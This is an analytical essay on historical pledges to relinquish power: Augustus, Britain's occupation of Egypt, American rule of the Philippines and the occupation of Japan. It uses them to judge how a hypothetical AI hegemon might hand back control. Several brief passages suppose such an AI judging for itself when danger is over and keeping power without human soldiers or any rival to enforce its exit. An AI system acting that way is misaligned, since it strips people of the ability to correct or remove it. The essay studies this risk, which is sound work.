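After Caesar's murder, his ally Mark Antony passed a law that made it a capital crime to propose or accept a dictatorship. The law abolished the office but left the generals in control of their armies. The next year Antony, Lepidus and Caesar's heir Octavian used their armies to obtain joint powers for five years, again to reform the state, and later extended them. By 30 BC Octavian had defeated Antony and pushed Lepidus aside.

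In January 27 BC, Octavian announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people. The Senate gave him the name Augustus and a ten-year command over the provinces that supposedly still needed pacifying, including Gaul, Syria and most of Spain. Cassius Dio, who wrote more than two centuries later, says that Augustus promised to give the provinces back early if he pacified them early. Most of the legions were stationed there, which Dio thought was the real reason Augustus wanted those provinces.

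Augustus had therefore pledged a handover with a date and a condition. When the ten years ran out, he received another five, then five more, then three terms of ten. The last renewal came in AD 13, the year before he died. Dio adds that later emperors, who held their power for life from the start, still celebrated every tenth year as if they were renewing it.

Each renewal gave the Senate a formal chance to refuse. But refusing meant opposing the man who commanded the army, and the longer Augustus ruled, the less anyone knew how to govern without him. The historian Tacitus remarked that few people alive at the end of his reign had seen the republic. To keep the soldiers on his side, Augustus also set up a treasury in AD 6 to pay their retirement bonuses and put a large sum of his own money into it.

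From 23 BC, Augustus also held the powers of a tribune for life, including the veto that had once protected citizens from dictators. When Romans offered him the dictatorship in 22 BC, he turned it down. *Dictator* explains that he had found other ways to rule absolutely.

Augustus claimed that he had restored liberty. He and his supporters meant freedom from civil unrest and foreign interference, according to Brewminate, a history website. Romans had long thought of liberty as the opposite of domination by one man, and restoring it in that sense would have required him to step down. His definition gave him a reason to stay in power, because stepping down would have risked unrest and foreign interference.

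### Three later tests

Machiavelli gives the best-known defence of the early dictatorship in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* from the 1510s. He argues that Rome was enslaved by long commands, not by the office of dictator, which some writers had blamed for Caesar's tyranny. If the title had not existed, he writes, the tyrants would have used another, because "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". Augustus's rule supports this, since he refused the title and had the power anyway. In a later chapter Machiavelli adds that soldiers who served for years under one general forgot the Senate and followed only him.

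Machiavelli thought the early dictators were safe because they had short terms and limited authority, and because the Roman people were not yet corrupt. He also wanted every republic to provide for emergencies in its laws. Ordinary institutions are slow, so a republic without such a law must either break its rules or perish. Once people are used to breaking rules for good purposes, somebody will break them for bad ones.

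He overstated one of the limits when he said that dictators could not make new institutions. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, whom van den Berge cites, lists seven who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. His claim that no dictator ever did harm depends on excluding Sulla and Caesar, on the ground that they did not take office in the ordinary way. Excluding them is reasonable as history, but it won't help people who have to judge a new ruler before they know how he will turn out.

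The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, offered a test in *Dictatorship* (1926) that people could apply at the start of a dictatorship. It distinguishes a commissarial dictator, who has exceptional powers but takes office under an existing constitution and stays within its framework, from a sovereign dictator, who rules after the old legal order has gone and creates a new one. Schmitt thought Sulla and Caesar shared only a title with the early dictators. But a ruler can blur the distinction, as Sulla did when he claimed to be restoring the old republic while rewriting its constitution.

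Schmitt observed that a revolutionary party may call its rule provisional, saying it will last only until the people can freely express their will, and then decide for itself when that time has come. An AI hegemon would be in much the same position. There is no world constitution under which it could be appointed or which it could restore when it left, so it would probably be a sovereign dictator in Schmitt's sense even if it intended to be a commissarial one.

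In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter set out eleven rules for emergency government. Before it begins, there must be a specific provision for ending it, and afterward the return to the earlier state of affairs must be as complete as possible. The ninth rule is that the people who hold emergency power must never decide when it ends, and another rule bars them from making the decision to start it.

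Germany's 1919 constitution seemed to follow the ninth rule. Article 48 let the president take emergency measures and let the Reichstag, the parliament, revoke them. But the president could also dissolve the Reichstag, even for revoking a measure. When it voted down an emergency budget decree in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and soon issued a new version of the decree.

Rossiter admired the Roman dictatorship, although it only partly met his ninth rule. A dictator who had completed his task ordinarily decided for himself when to resign. This did little harm because everyone could see whether he had lifted a siege or held an election. It would be much harder to see whether AI had stopped being dangerous. William Quirk, who introduced a later edition of Rossiter's book, noticed a similar difficulty with the American war on terrorism. Most of Rossiter's rules assume that the crisis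 will end, but the government was already saying that this one might not.

### The four questions applied

| Question | Early dictatorship | Augustus |
|---|---|---|
| What does the ruler hand over? | The whole command, including the army | Formal authority and the quieter provinces, but not most of the legions |
| What is the end condition? | The end of a stated task, with six months as a possible outer limit | Ten years, or earlier if he pacified the provinces |
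| Who judges? | The dictator, in full view of everyone else | The Senate by vote, and Augustus in practice |
| Who can enforce it? | Consuls, tribunes and soldiers who were also voters | Nobody |

Augustus's command had a definite end date, which the early dictators may not have had, and the Senate voted on every renewal, so on paper it satisfied Rossiter's ninth rule. But the senators could not safely vote no. In Cincinnatus's time, a dictator who refused to leave would have needed help from the citizens he was trying to dominate, while Augustus had an army that depended on him for its pay and pensions. Roman commanders needed years to win that kind of loyalty, but an AI hegemon would not need to win it if its forces required no human soldiers.

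## Egypt and the Philippines: leaving when ready, and leaving on a date

A Roman dictator ruled fellow citizens, who voted and served in the army. Britain in Egypt and the United States in the Philippines ruled people who had no vote in London or Washington. Britain said it would leave once order was secure, and its last garrison left 74 years after the first arrived. The United States made a similar promise in 1916, but in 1934 Congress replaced it with a timetable, and the Philippines became independent on the scheduled day in 1946.

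### "When order is secure"

In 1882 Egypt was nominally a province of the Ottoman Empire under a hereditary viceroy, the khedive. It owed Europeans a great deal of money, and Britain and France had supervised its finances since the 1870s. An army colonel, Ahmed Urabi, led a movement against this control. After riots in Alexandria killed about 50 foreigners in June, British warships bombarded the port, and in September a British army defeated Urabi and occupied the country. The usual explanation is that Britain acted reluctantly, to protect the Suez Canal, its route to India, from disorder in Egypt. Hopkins disputes this in *The Victorians and Africa* and finds the causes in Britain itself.

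Even before its main army landed in Egypt, Britain had promised to leave. On 10 August 1882 Sir Henry Drummond Wolff, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether the government meant to occupy the country indefinitely. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Prime Minister William Gladstone replied that "of all things in the world" this was what Britain would not do, and that doing so would break pledges already given to Europe. Hall Gardner's *Comparing and Contrasting Global Hegemonies* quotes the French politician Georges Clemenceau's speech against joining the expedition, in which he asked French ministers how they planned to get out again. He also mocked Britain's claim that it would stay only provisionally, citing Malta and Cyprus.

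According to a later British inquiry, the *Report of the Special Mission to Egypt under Lord Milner* (Qatar Digital Library), Britain originally intended to leave once it was reasonably certain that order would last and that foreign residents and their property were safe.

By that test, Britain might have left in 1883. The war secretary had estimated that spring that the troops would be needed for about six more months. In August, as the six months ran out, an MP asked Gladstone what had become of his promise. Gladstone answered, according to Hansard, that the six months had been a conjecture and not a pledge. Another MP pointed out that Lord Dufferin, Britain's envoy, had reported in April that Egypt was completely tranquil. Gladstone agreed that nothing could be more satisfactory on that score. But he explained that cholera had delayed reorganization, that Britain wanted to leave behind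 something firmer than the government that had fallen, and that the troops would stay until Britain had finished its work.

So the government accepted that Egypt was calm but set a harder condition for leaving, which was that the new institutions had to be likely to last. Dufferin's list of what had to improve first included the peasants' debts, exhausted soil, and canals that needed clearing. In any year, a government that wanted to stay could find something on such a list that still needed improvement.

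Britain did start to leave. Dispatches in The Gazette show that in November 1883 the foreign secretary approved a plan to cut the garrison to 3,000 men and move it to Alexandria. Four days later rebels in the Sudan, which Egypt ruled, destroyed an Egyptian army, and Britain dropped the plan. The emergency was real, and ministers could have been sincere in 1882 and still acted as they did. A large country with poor neighbours and heavy debts will usually have some trouble that looks like a reason to delay withdrawal.

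Writers often repeat that Britain promised to leave Egypt 66 times between 1882 and 1922. Gardner gives this figure, citing A. J. P. Taylor's diplomatic history *The Struggle for Mastery in Europe*. Mansfield, in *The Road to Suez*, mentions another estimate, of 72 promises between 1882 and 1907. Both counts cannot be right if they measure the same thing, because the longer period includes the shorter one but has fewer promises. Neither Gardner nor Mansfield lists the promises or explains what counts as one. When Gladstone told MPs in 1883 that his views had not changed, for example, he was either making a new promise or referring to an old one, and the total depends on how such statements are counted. British ministers certainly gave the assurance many times, but neither number is reliable enough to quote as fact.

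The British most often justified postponing withdrawal by saying that Egyptians had not yet proved able to govern themselves. Mansfield calls this excuse self-generating. British advisers held the real power in all the important departments, so Egyptian ministers had no chance to prove themselves. Egypt's prime minister once asked Colin Scott-Moncrieff, who ran irrigation, whether he wanted an able man or a nonentity as minister of public works. Scott-Moncrieff asked for a nonentity and got one. Country Studies' *The Occupiers* describes the same problem with the khedive's authority. Britain intended to leave once he had recovered it, but he had lost it partly because a foreign army had rescued him.

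Lord Cromer, the British agent in Cairo from 1883 to 1907, effectively ruled Egypt, and London nearly always accepted his judgment about it. He was therefore the person best placed to declare Egypt ready, but he would have lost most of his power by doing so.

The historian Niall Ferguson sees advantages in a pledge of withdrawal, "provided you do not actually mean it or do it" (quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's hostile review, *What price an American Empire?*, 2004). He believes the occupation was good for Egypt because it kept up payments on the foreign debt, which attracted investment. Whether or not it was, he is right that the promise was useful to Britain. It reassured other European governments, and because it had no date, Britain never clearly broke it.

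### The convention of 1887

Lord Salisbury, a later prime minister, came closest to accepting a date. In 1887 his envoy Drummond Wolff, who had earlier questioned Gladstone, signed a convention with the Ottoman government. Salisbury described the terms to the House of Lords that June, as recorded in Hansard. British troops would leave three years after ratification, but if there was danger at that point, from inside or outside Egypt, they would stay until it passed. After they left, Britain could send them back if there was a danger of invasion, internal disorder, or Egypt's government failing to meet its international obligations.

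A peer asked who would judge whether a return was necessary. Salisbury answered that Britain would keep the Ottoman government informed but had refused to make its consent a condition, because a danger could arise at any moment. So under the three-year limit, the troops would have left only if Egypt was quiet in 1890, and Britain could have sent them back afterward on its own judgment.

Some British politicians thought the terms too generous. Lord Carnarvon warned Salisbury that he had gone to the very edge of what was prudent. France and Russia thought them not generous enough, and they threatened the sultan until the agreement collapsed, according to Valkoun's *Britská zahraniční politika a Egypt v 80. letech 19. století*. Hansard's *The Anglo-Egyptian Convention* records a minister telling the Commons in July that no talks were under way or likely to resume soon. The French had good reason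 to distrust a treaty that would have made a second occupation legal, but by blocking it they left Britain in Egypt with no departure date.

Other European powers could make the occupation inconvenient for Britain, because they had a say over Egypt's budget and Germany wanted colonial concessions in return for its support. France gave up its opposition in 1904 in exchange for a free hand in Morocco, and promised in the two governments' joint declaration not to ask Britain to set a time limit. A British dispatch from the same day, which Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador reproduces, describes the occupation as "at first regarded as temporary" but now firmly established "by the force of circumstances". Britain had made its promise to leave largely to the European powers. France, which cared most about that promise, had now given up its claim, and nobody had consulted the Egyptians.

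### Independence with exceptions

Salisbury had also told the Lords that Britain could not declare a protectorate over Egypt because it had repeatedly pledged not to. In 1914, after the Ottoman Empire entered the First World War on Germany's side, Britain declared a protectorate and replaced the khedive with his uncle.

Two days after the armistice in 1918, the nationalist leader Saad Zaghlul asked to take Egypt's case for independence to London. Britain refused and deported him to Malta the following March, which set off strikes and an uprising across Egypt. After his release, he took a delegation to the peace conference in Paris. On the day the delegation arrived, the United States recognized the British protectorate, according to The National Archives' *100 years ago*.

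By the end of 1921 Britain had deported Zaghlul again, this time to the Seychelles. Lord Allenby, the high commissioner, had concluded that only "coercion or concession" would work, according to a British memorandum in the Qatar Digital Library's *Printed papers on the political situation and military policy in Egypt*. He thought coercion much less feasible than it had been in 1919, and threatened to resign unless the cabinet chose concession. On 28 February 1922 Britain declared Egypt independent.

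The declaration, also in the Qatar Digital Library, reserved four matters "absolutely" to British discretion: the empire's communications, Egypt's defence, the protection of foreigners and minorities, and the Sudan. These reservations would last until the two governments agreed on something else, so Britain could keep control of all four by not agreeing. Six attempts at a treaty failed over the next 14 years.

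A seventh succeeded in 1936, when Egyptians feared Mussolini's ambitions in Africa and wanted an ally. The treaty formally ended the occupation and limited Britain to 10,000 troops near the canal in peacetime. After 20 years Egypt could ask a third party to judge whether British troops were still necessary, which Britain had previously decided alone. But within three years Britain was at war and its troops had returned in large numbers. In 1942 British tanks surrounded the palace to make the king appoint a government that Britain wanted. After the war Britain had 80,000 troops in the canal zone, eight times the limit.

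By the early 1950s Britain had less reason to stay. India had become independent in 1947, so the canal no longer led to a British possession there. Turkey had joined NATO, and British commanders no longer considered Egypt vital. Egyptian guerrillas were also attacking the base. In July 1954 Britain agreed with the government of Gamal Abdel Nasser to withdraw within twenty months. Smith (1979) calls this a defeat for the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, who had wanted to keep air bases. Britain met the deadline whether the last troops left on 31 March 1956, as Mansfield says, or in June, as other accounts say.

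Britain was back in Egypt before the end of 1956. Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal company in July, and in the autumn Britain and France, in secret agreement with Israel, attacked Egypt to regain control of the canal. The Soviet Union threatened them with nuclear weapons, and the United States threatened to stop supporting the pound, which was already falling. Britain and France withdrew within weeks. The Egyptians could not have expelled them alone. Britain left because a stronger country insisted, and no stronger country would exist to make an AI hegemon leave.

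### "A stable government"

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898, after a war that had begun over Cuba, and paid Spain $20 million for them. Filipino rebels had already declared independence and held most of the country outside Manila. They fought the Americans from 1899 to 1902 and lost. More than 4,000 American soldiers and about 20,000 Filipino fighters died, as did perhaps 200,000 civilians, many from hunger and disease.

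The Americans called their rule of the Philippines a preparation for self-government but set no date for ending it. In 1916 the Senate voted for independence within two to four years, but the House of Representatives removed the deadline. In the preamble to the Jones Act, which became law that August, Congress declared instead that the United States would withdraw "as soon as a stable government can be established therein".

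The Jones Act was better than Gladstone's pledge in one respect. It gave Filipinos an elected senate as well as the lower house they already had, and the governor-general of the time replaced most American officials with Filipinos. Filipino politicians therefore had a chance to show how well they could govern, which Cromer had denied to Egyptians, though the United States still judged the result.

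In December 1920 President Woodrow Wilson told Congress that the Filipinos had met the condition for independence by maintaining a stable government, and should now have it. His party had just lost the election, and Congress ignored him. The next president, Warren Harding, sent General Leonard Wood and W. Cameron Forbes, a former governor-general, to investigate. They criticized the courts, the public health service and the management of the national bank, which had lost a great deal of money. In October 1921 they reported that withdrawal would betray the Filipinos, who needed more time to master the powers they already had. Harding made Wood governor-general.

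Within a year, an outgoing president and his successor's envoys had judged the same government by the same test and reached opposite conclusions. Stability is partly a matter of opinion, but the government hadn't become noticeably less stable between December and October. Different people were now judging it, and running a real government had also given the Filipinos real failures for Wood and Forbes to find.

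### Why Congress set a date

Thirteen years later Congress stopped asking whether the Filipinos were ready, mainly because many Americans had begun to want the islands to be independent. Philippine sugar entered the United States free of duty, and American growers of beet and cane wanted a tariff on it, as did American investors in Cuban sugar, which was already taxed. Dairy farmers objected to Philippine coconut oil, an ingredient of margarine. Taxing these goods as foreign was awkward while the islands belonged to the United States.

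Labour unions and opponents of immigration made a similar complaint about Filipino migrants. Filipinos were American nationals, so the laws that excluded other Asians did not apply to them. About 45,000 lived on the mainland by 1930. Many worked on farms in the West, where unions accused them of lowering wages. In January 1930 white mobs in Watsonville, California, attacked Filipino workers for several days and killed one.

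Others supported independence on principle. Some Americans had opposed empire since 1898, and Filipino leaders had been sending missions to Washington since 1919. They had failed to get a date for independence in prosperous years, but farmers and unions joined them during the Depression and supplied the votes.

Congress passed a first independence law in January 1933 over President Herbert Hoover's veto. The Philippine legislature rejected it, partly because it let the United States keep military bases and partly because of a rivalry between Filipino leaders. The Tydings-McDuffie Act of March 1934 gave up the army bases and left the naval ones for later negotiation, and the legislature accepted it. Filipinos would write a constitution and run their own domestic affairs for ten years, while the United States kept control of foreign relations. Independence would follow on the first 4 July after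 the ten years ended, without anyone having to certify that the country was ready. The new government took office in November 1935, which fixed the date as 4 July 1946.

Americans got what they wanted from the law before Filipinos got independence. The law cut Filipino immigration to 50 people a year as soon as the legislature accepted it, with an exception for Hawaii, where sugar planters needed workers. Limits on duty-free sugar, coconut oil and rope began with the new government, and taxes on Philippine exports were to start in its sixth year.

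Japan invaded in December 1941 and held most of the islands until 1945. In June 1944, Congress authorized the president to bring independence forward, though the same resolution let him negotiate for bases. The battle to retake Manila the next year killed about 100,000 civilians and destroyed much of the city. The Philippines became independent on 4 July 1946, although Congress could have cited the occupation and destruction as reasons for delay.

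### What the United States kept

The new country was poor and needed American money for reconstruction. A trade law passed by the US Congress in April 1946 barred the Philippines from changing the value of its currency against the dollar without the American president's agreement. The law also gave Americans the same rights as Filipinos to own mines, forests and public utilities, which the Philippine constitution reserved for citizens. The US Congress held back larger payments for war damage until the Philippines accepted the trade terms. To grant the ownership rights, the Philippine Congress had to amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote, and it reached that majority after refusing to seat several opponents. The special rights lasted until 1974.

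In 1947 the Philippines agreed to give the United States military bases rent-free for 99 years, and the two governments later shortened the term to end in 1991. That September the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty by 12 votes to 11, and the last American forces left the naval base at Subic Bay in November 1992. The United States had less to lose by then, because the Cold War had ended and a volcanic eruption had buried its largest air base in ash. Even so, Filipinos were able to end the American bases through a vote in their own Senate, whereas under the Jones Act they could only ask for independence.

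### The two cases compared

| Question | Britain in Egypt, from 1882 | Jones Act, 1916 | Tydings-McDuffie Act, 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the ruler hand over? | Control of the country, but with four exceptions in 1922 | Sovereignty | Sovereignty, with naval bases left for negotiation |
| What is the end condition? | Secure order, and later durable institutions | A stable government | 4 July after ten years of self-government |
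| Who judges? | British ministers, mostly on their agent's advice | The American president and Congress | Nobody needs to |
| Who can enforce it? | Rival powers a little, until 1904, and Egyptians by revolt | Nobody outside the United States | Nobody outside the United States |

The date made the biggest difference to the third question. Everyone can see when a ruler misses a date, but a ruler that judges readiness for itself can always delay leaving without openly breaking its word. Soares's condition for an AI hegemon, that the acute danger should be over, resembles Gladstone's in this respect.

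Setting a date did not help with the fourth question, because Filipinos had no way to make Congress keep the 1934 law, and Congress could have repealed it at any time. Congress kept the law because enough Americans still wanted it to.

This suggests that the date only recorded a decision to leave. The votes in Congress support this. The House refused a date in 1916, when Americans had no strong reason to leave, and both houses accepted one in the 1930s, when farmers and unions had such a reason. Filipinos were not clearly more ready in 1934 than in 1920, when Wilson had already declared that they met the condition. Egypt fits the same pattern. Britain refused to commit to a number of months in 1883 and accepted three years with a large exception in 1887. In 1954, after its generals had decided that they could do without the base, it agreed to a deadline of twenty months and kept it.

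The date itself probably mattered too, however, because it changed what would happen if Congress did nothing. Under the Jones Act, the United States would stay unless Congress acted, whereas after 1934 anyone who wanted to stay had to win a majority for a new law. In 1938 Paul McNutt, the senior American official in Manila, publicly called for independence to be reconsidered because Japan was at war in China, but Congress did not change the date. In 1946 the Philippines had a ruined capital, armed peasant rebels and bitter disputes over who had collaborated with Japan. Opponents of independence could easily have argued that the country lacked a stable government, which under the Jones Act would have been a reason to stay.

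Ten years of preparation also made it easier for the United States to leave. Filipinos wrote a constitution, elected a president and began building an army because they knew when they would need them. American sugar growers had reason to defend the schedule because it included a tariff they wanted. Britain's open-ended promise to leave Egypt gave nobody in London a similar interest in a departure date.

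A date therefore seems to help a ruler that is inclined to leave but might be distracted or change its mind. It would not have got Britain out of Egypt in 1890, when the route to India still mattered, and the exception in the 1887 convention would have let Britain stay without breaking the treaty. Other countries can still learn how committed a future ruler is to leaving if they ask for a date while it needs their consent. When Salisbury insisted on an exception for danger, and on judging for himself when to return, the French and the Russians could see how little his promise to leave in three years bound him.

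## The occupation of Japan, 1945 to 1952

The United States had far more power in Japan after 1945 than Britain ever had in Egypt. Japan had surrendered unconditionally, and General Douglas MacArthur, the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, could overrule its emperor, cabinet and courts. Yet Japan became independent again in April 1952, after less than seven years. No other ruler in these cases came so close to total power and gave it up so early, although American troops never left.

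### The exit terms

On 26 July 1945 the United States, Britain and China announced the terms on which Japan could surrender. The *Potsdam Declaration* (1945), in the National Diet Library's text, stated that they would occupy parts of the country until there was convincing proof that Japan could no longer make war. They would withdraw once they had achieved their aims and the Japanese people had freely established a peaceful and responsible government. The declaration set no date for withdrawal and did not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met. It also limited Japan's sovereignty to its four main islands and "such minor islands as we determine", which later mattered a great deal to Okinawa.

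According to State Department records, MacArthur expected the Japanese to dispute what these terms required of them, starting with an order to surrender their diplomatic archives. President Harry Truman therefore approved a message to MacArthur, which the White House (1945) released that September. It read, "Our relations with Japan do not rest on a contractual basis", and MacArthur was to accept no questions from the Japanese about how far his authority went. The United States would keep to the Potsdam terms because it had stated them in good faith as part of its own policy, not because it owed this to Japan.

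The Japanese could not remove MacArthur, but he answered to an elected president who could dismiss him at any time. Truman did so in April 1951, after they clashed over the Korean War.

### Nine days in February

The occupiers remade much of the country. They dissolved the army and navy, tried wartime leaders and barred about 200,000 people from public life. Women voted for the first time in April 1946. The Japanese government bought land from landlords and sold it cheaply to their tenants, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth. New laws protected unions and extended compulsory schooling from six years to nine. MacArthur did most of this through Japanese ministries, as Truman had instructed, so Japan still had a working government when the occupation ended.

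MacArthur had also asked the cabinet to revise the constitution of 1889, but the minister in charge, Matsumoto Joji, wanted to leave most of the emperor's powers alone. MacArthur was in a hurry because the Far Eastern Commission, which represented eleven countries that had fought Japan, was about to start work in Washington and would want a say. He decided that his own staff should write the constitution.

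On 4 February 1946 General Courtney Whitney told the occupation's Government Section to start drafting a constitution in secret. Eight committees produced 92 articles, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft* (2003). Beate Sirota, who was 22, wrote the clauses on women's equality. MacArthur approved the final text on 12 February, and Whitney gave it to Japanese ministers the next day. They had come to hear what he thought of Matsumoto's version. The National Diet Library's *Records of the Meeting when GHQ Draft was Presented to Japanese Government* (2003) describes them as "absolutely shocked". Whitney warned them that MacArthur might take the draft to the public himself if they refused it. The cabinet accepted it in substance on 22 February.

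The Japanese changed parts of the American draft constitution. They added a right to a minimum standard of living and a second house of the Diet, Japan's parliament. The lower house passed the constitution by 421 votes to 8, and it took effect on 3 May 1947. Article 9 renounces war and forbids Japan to maintain armed forces. Officials in Washington had recommended a constitutional convention or a referendum, but Japan held neither. Occupation censors stopped newspapers from reporting that Americans had written the draft. Many Japanese liked the new constitution, but they had little chance to choose a different one.

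The drafters wrote a clause that barred any future amendment from limiting or cancelling the freedoms in the constitution. MacArthur ordered them to take it out, according to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946* (2003). An amendment still needs the approval of two-thirds of all members of each house and then a majority in a referendum.

The Far Eastern Commission agreed unanimously in *Provisions for the Review of a New Japanese Constitution (FEC-031/41)* (1946) that the Diet should review the constitution between one and two years after it took effect, and that the commission might require a referendum. The Australian member warned that the Japanese could accuse the commission of breaking faith if it hid this decision from them while they were planning ceremonies for the new constitution. The American member wanted to delay the announcement, partly because MacArthur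 did not want to discredit the constitution just as the Japanese were adopting it.

MacArthur told Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru about the review in January 1947. Yoshida replied that he had "carefully noted the contents", according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan*. That March the commission released its decision to the press, but only outside Japan, according to an Australian cable sent the next day, *Embassy in Washington to Department of External Affairs* (1947). (The Diet Library dates the announcement to March 1948, apparently by mistake.) The two years ended in May 1949 without an amendment. The Japanese therefore had this formal opportunity to revise the constitution while the army that wrote it was still in charge.

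### From reform to recovery

In March 1947 MacArthur told reporters it was time to talk about a peace treaty. He thought the occupation had achieved its military aims and had nearly achieved its political ones. The United States proposed a conference that summer, but the Soviet Union objected to the procedure and the conference was not held.

By 1948 Washington's aims in Japan had changed, because the Cold War had begun, the communists were winning in China, and a poor, disarmed Japan looked like an easy target. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, visited in March and reported that a peace treaty would be premature. In October the National Security Council adopted recommendations based on his report. According to the National Diet Library's *Shift in Occupation Policy* (2006), these included a stronger police force, the return of purged politicians and businessmen, a larger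 American naval base at Yokosuka and long-term control of Okinawa.

The cost of aid pushed American policy in the same direction. The United States gave Japan about $2 billion in food, fuel and other aid during the occupation, and Congress wanted to stop paying. The Potsdam terms had allowed the Allies to take reparations in goods and to forbid industries that could rearm Japan. A revised policy, quoted in *Why did America remove three paragraphs from NSC 13/1* (2011), ended the removal of factories as reparations and lifted all limits on peaceful industry so that Japan could support itself.

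This turn helped the Japanese economy but delayed the handover. Under the revised policy, American officials were not to press for a treaty yet, and were meanwhile to prepare the Japanese for the eventual end of Allied control. As in Egypt, the occupying power found a new condition for leaving once it had largely met the first. Washington now wanted Japan to be on its side as well as disarmed.

### Why the occupation ended

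In April 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, argued for a peace treaty in a meeting with the military chiefs, who thought one premature. They would accept a treaty only if American forces stayed in Japan and the Soviet Union and communist China took part, and Acheson pointed out that these conditions were incompatible. The State Department's *Japanese Peace Treaty* (1950) records him saying that he could live without a treaty if the present situation could last indefinitely, but that any military occupation "begins after a certain time to run downhill". He said that the Japanese had recovered from the shock of defeat and wanted their freedom, and that if the United States waited, it might end up with bases among a hostile population. He did not mention that the United States had promised to end the occupation.

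One way to keep control was to use the pledge's own wording. The State Department's *Basis for Discussion by the Secretary of State With the Foreign Ministers*, from the same spring, sets out an option that would have returned domestic government, trade and diplomacy to Japan but kept the occupation's legal powers over security, on the stated ground that the Allies had not yet achieved the security aims of Potsdam. Japan then had no army, navy or air force. Defence officials wanted to be able to use these powers in any urgent matter, including matters the treaty covered.

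The Korean War began that June and strengthened both sides' arguments. The United States sent its divisions from Japan to Korea, and Japanese workers repaired its vehicles and loaded its ships. The military chiefs did not want to give up their freedom to act in Japan during a war. But the war also made Japan's cooperation more valuable, and it would be hard to keep if the Japanese felt like prisoners. In January 1951 Truman sent John Foster Dulles to negotiate without waiting for the fighting to end. Acheson circulated a draft of Dulles's instructions in *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of Defense (Marshall)*. The draft gave the main purpose of the settlement as bringing Japan into the free world's resistance to communism. It added that the United States could still control when the treaty took effect by choosing when to ratify it.

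In April, the Joint Chiefs were still asking for a delay. According to the State Department's *Memorandum on the Substance of Discussions*, Dulles answered that Japan was wholeheartedly on the American side but that this could change quickly. He said a treaty would be worthless if the United States had "to pound our fists" to get it.

Yoshida understood that the Americans needed bases in Japan. In May 1950 he sent his finance minister to Washington with a private message that Japan might itself invite American forces to stay after a treaty. Later that month he told reporters that the United States would keep no bases in Japan, according to The Press (1950), a New Zealand newspaper. When Dulles pressed him to rearm, Yoshida cited Japan's poverty, its neighbours' fears and the constitution that Americans had written. He accepted the bases and agreed to only a small force. This was a good bargain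 for the leader of an occupied country, and he could get it because he had bases to offer.

Strategic interest explains when the occupation ended much better than the pledge does. MacArthur thought Japan had nearly met the pledge's conditions in 1947, but the Americans stayed another five years. In 1950 some officials cited the same conditions as a reason to keep their powers, and by 1951 Dulles was urging Japan to rearm, which the Potsdam terms had been meant to prevent.

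The pledge still had some effect because it made staying look like a breach of faith, which a rival could exploit. Acheson warned the chiefs that the Soviet Union might propose a peace conference like the one the United States had suggested in 1947, and that Washington could not possibly refuse to attend. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, opposed any further occupation but would accept American troops if Japan freely agreed to them.

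### Three things a handover can mean

Japan and 48 other countries signed the peace treaty in San Francisco on 8 September 1951, but the Soviet Union refused to sign. When the treaty took effect on 28 April 1952, Japan regained formal sovereignty, meaning that its government no longer took orders from a foreign authority. When a ruler promises to hand over power, people may also expect that no foreign army will stay in the country without consent they can withdraw, and that they will be free to change the rules the ruler left behind. Japan gained sovereignty and these two freedoms at different times and to different degrees.

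The American outline of the peace treaty ("The World and Japan" Database, 1950) offered to bring Japan back as "an equal in the society of free peoples". But a security treaty that took effect on the same day as the peace treaty let the United States keep forces in Japan without any clear duty to defend it, and use them against large internal riots if the Japanese government asked. Japan could not give bases to another country without American consent. The security treaty would end only when both governments agreed that other arrangements had made it unnecessary, so the United States could keep it in force by refusing to agree, much as Britain kept its reserved powers in Egypt. About 260,000 American troops stayed. Fearey noted in *Memorandum by Mr. Robert A. Fearey* that Dulles had avoided the word "retention" when speaking of the forces because it might suggest that the occupation was continuing,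 but Washington put the word back into his speech.

A new treaty in 1960 committed the United States to defend Japan, removed the clause about riots and let either country leave after ten years with a year's notice. In 1969 President Richard Nixon decided to continue the treaty past 1970 and to make the bases less irritating to the Japanese "while retaining essential functions", according to *Policy Toward Japan* (1969). The United States still has more than 50,000 troops in Japan. Unlike in 1952, Japan has been able since 1970 to withdraw its consent to their presence, but no Japanese government has tried to do so.

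American rule lasted much longer in Okinawa, the largest of the Ryukyu Islands, which lie south of Japan's main islands. The peace treaty left the Ryukyus under American control, and American officials ran them mainly as a military base. Under their directive, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, China and Japan, Volume XIV*, civil administrators were to encourage democracy, but their primary duty was to create conditions in which the armed forces could carry out their mission. When Naha, the capital, elected a left-wing critic of the bases as mayor, the American high commissioner changed the law in 1957 to remove him from office.

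A policy paper from about 1953 in the same State Department volume recommended saying publicly that the United States would keep full powers "until conditions of peace and stability prevail in the Far East", partly to stop people from pressing for the islands' return. The United States gave back the small Amami group that year but kept the rest. It returned Okinawa on 15 May 1972, although it was still fighting in Vietnam and the stated condition had not been met. The Nixon Foundation's *RN and Prime Minister Sato* calls Okinawa the most urgent of the Japanese questions that Nixon's staff studied in 1969. American interests again decided the date. Protest was growing, Japan would soon be free to end the security treaty, and the United States could keep most of its bases on Okinawa if it gave up governing the island.

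The United States handed Okinawa over to the Japanese government rather than to the Okinawans. Okinawa has less than 1 per cent of Japan's land but about 70 per cent of the land in Japan used exclusively by American forces. In a 2019 referendum, 72 per cent of its voters opposed the landfill for a new American base, but the government in Tokyo carried on building.

Japan has never amended its constitution. In November 2026, 80 years after the emperor promulgated it, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae wanted an amendment proposal "in sight" by early 2027, according to Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). Her coalition had won more than two-thirds of the lower house that February but lacked even a majority in the upper house. Its two parties also disagreed about Article 9. One wanted to add a mention of the Self-Defense Forces, the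 military Japan has built up since the 1950s, to the existing wording, while the other wanted to delete the ban on armed forces.

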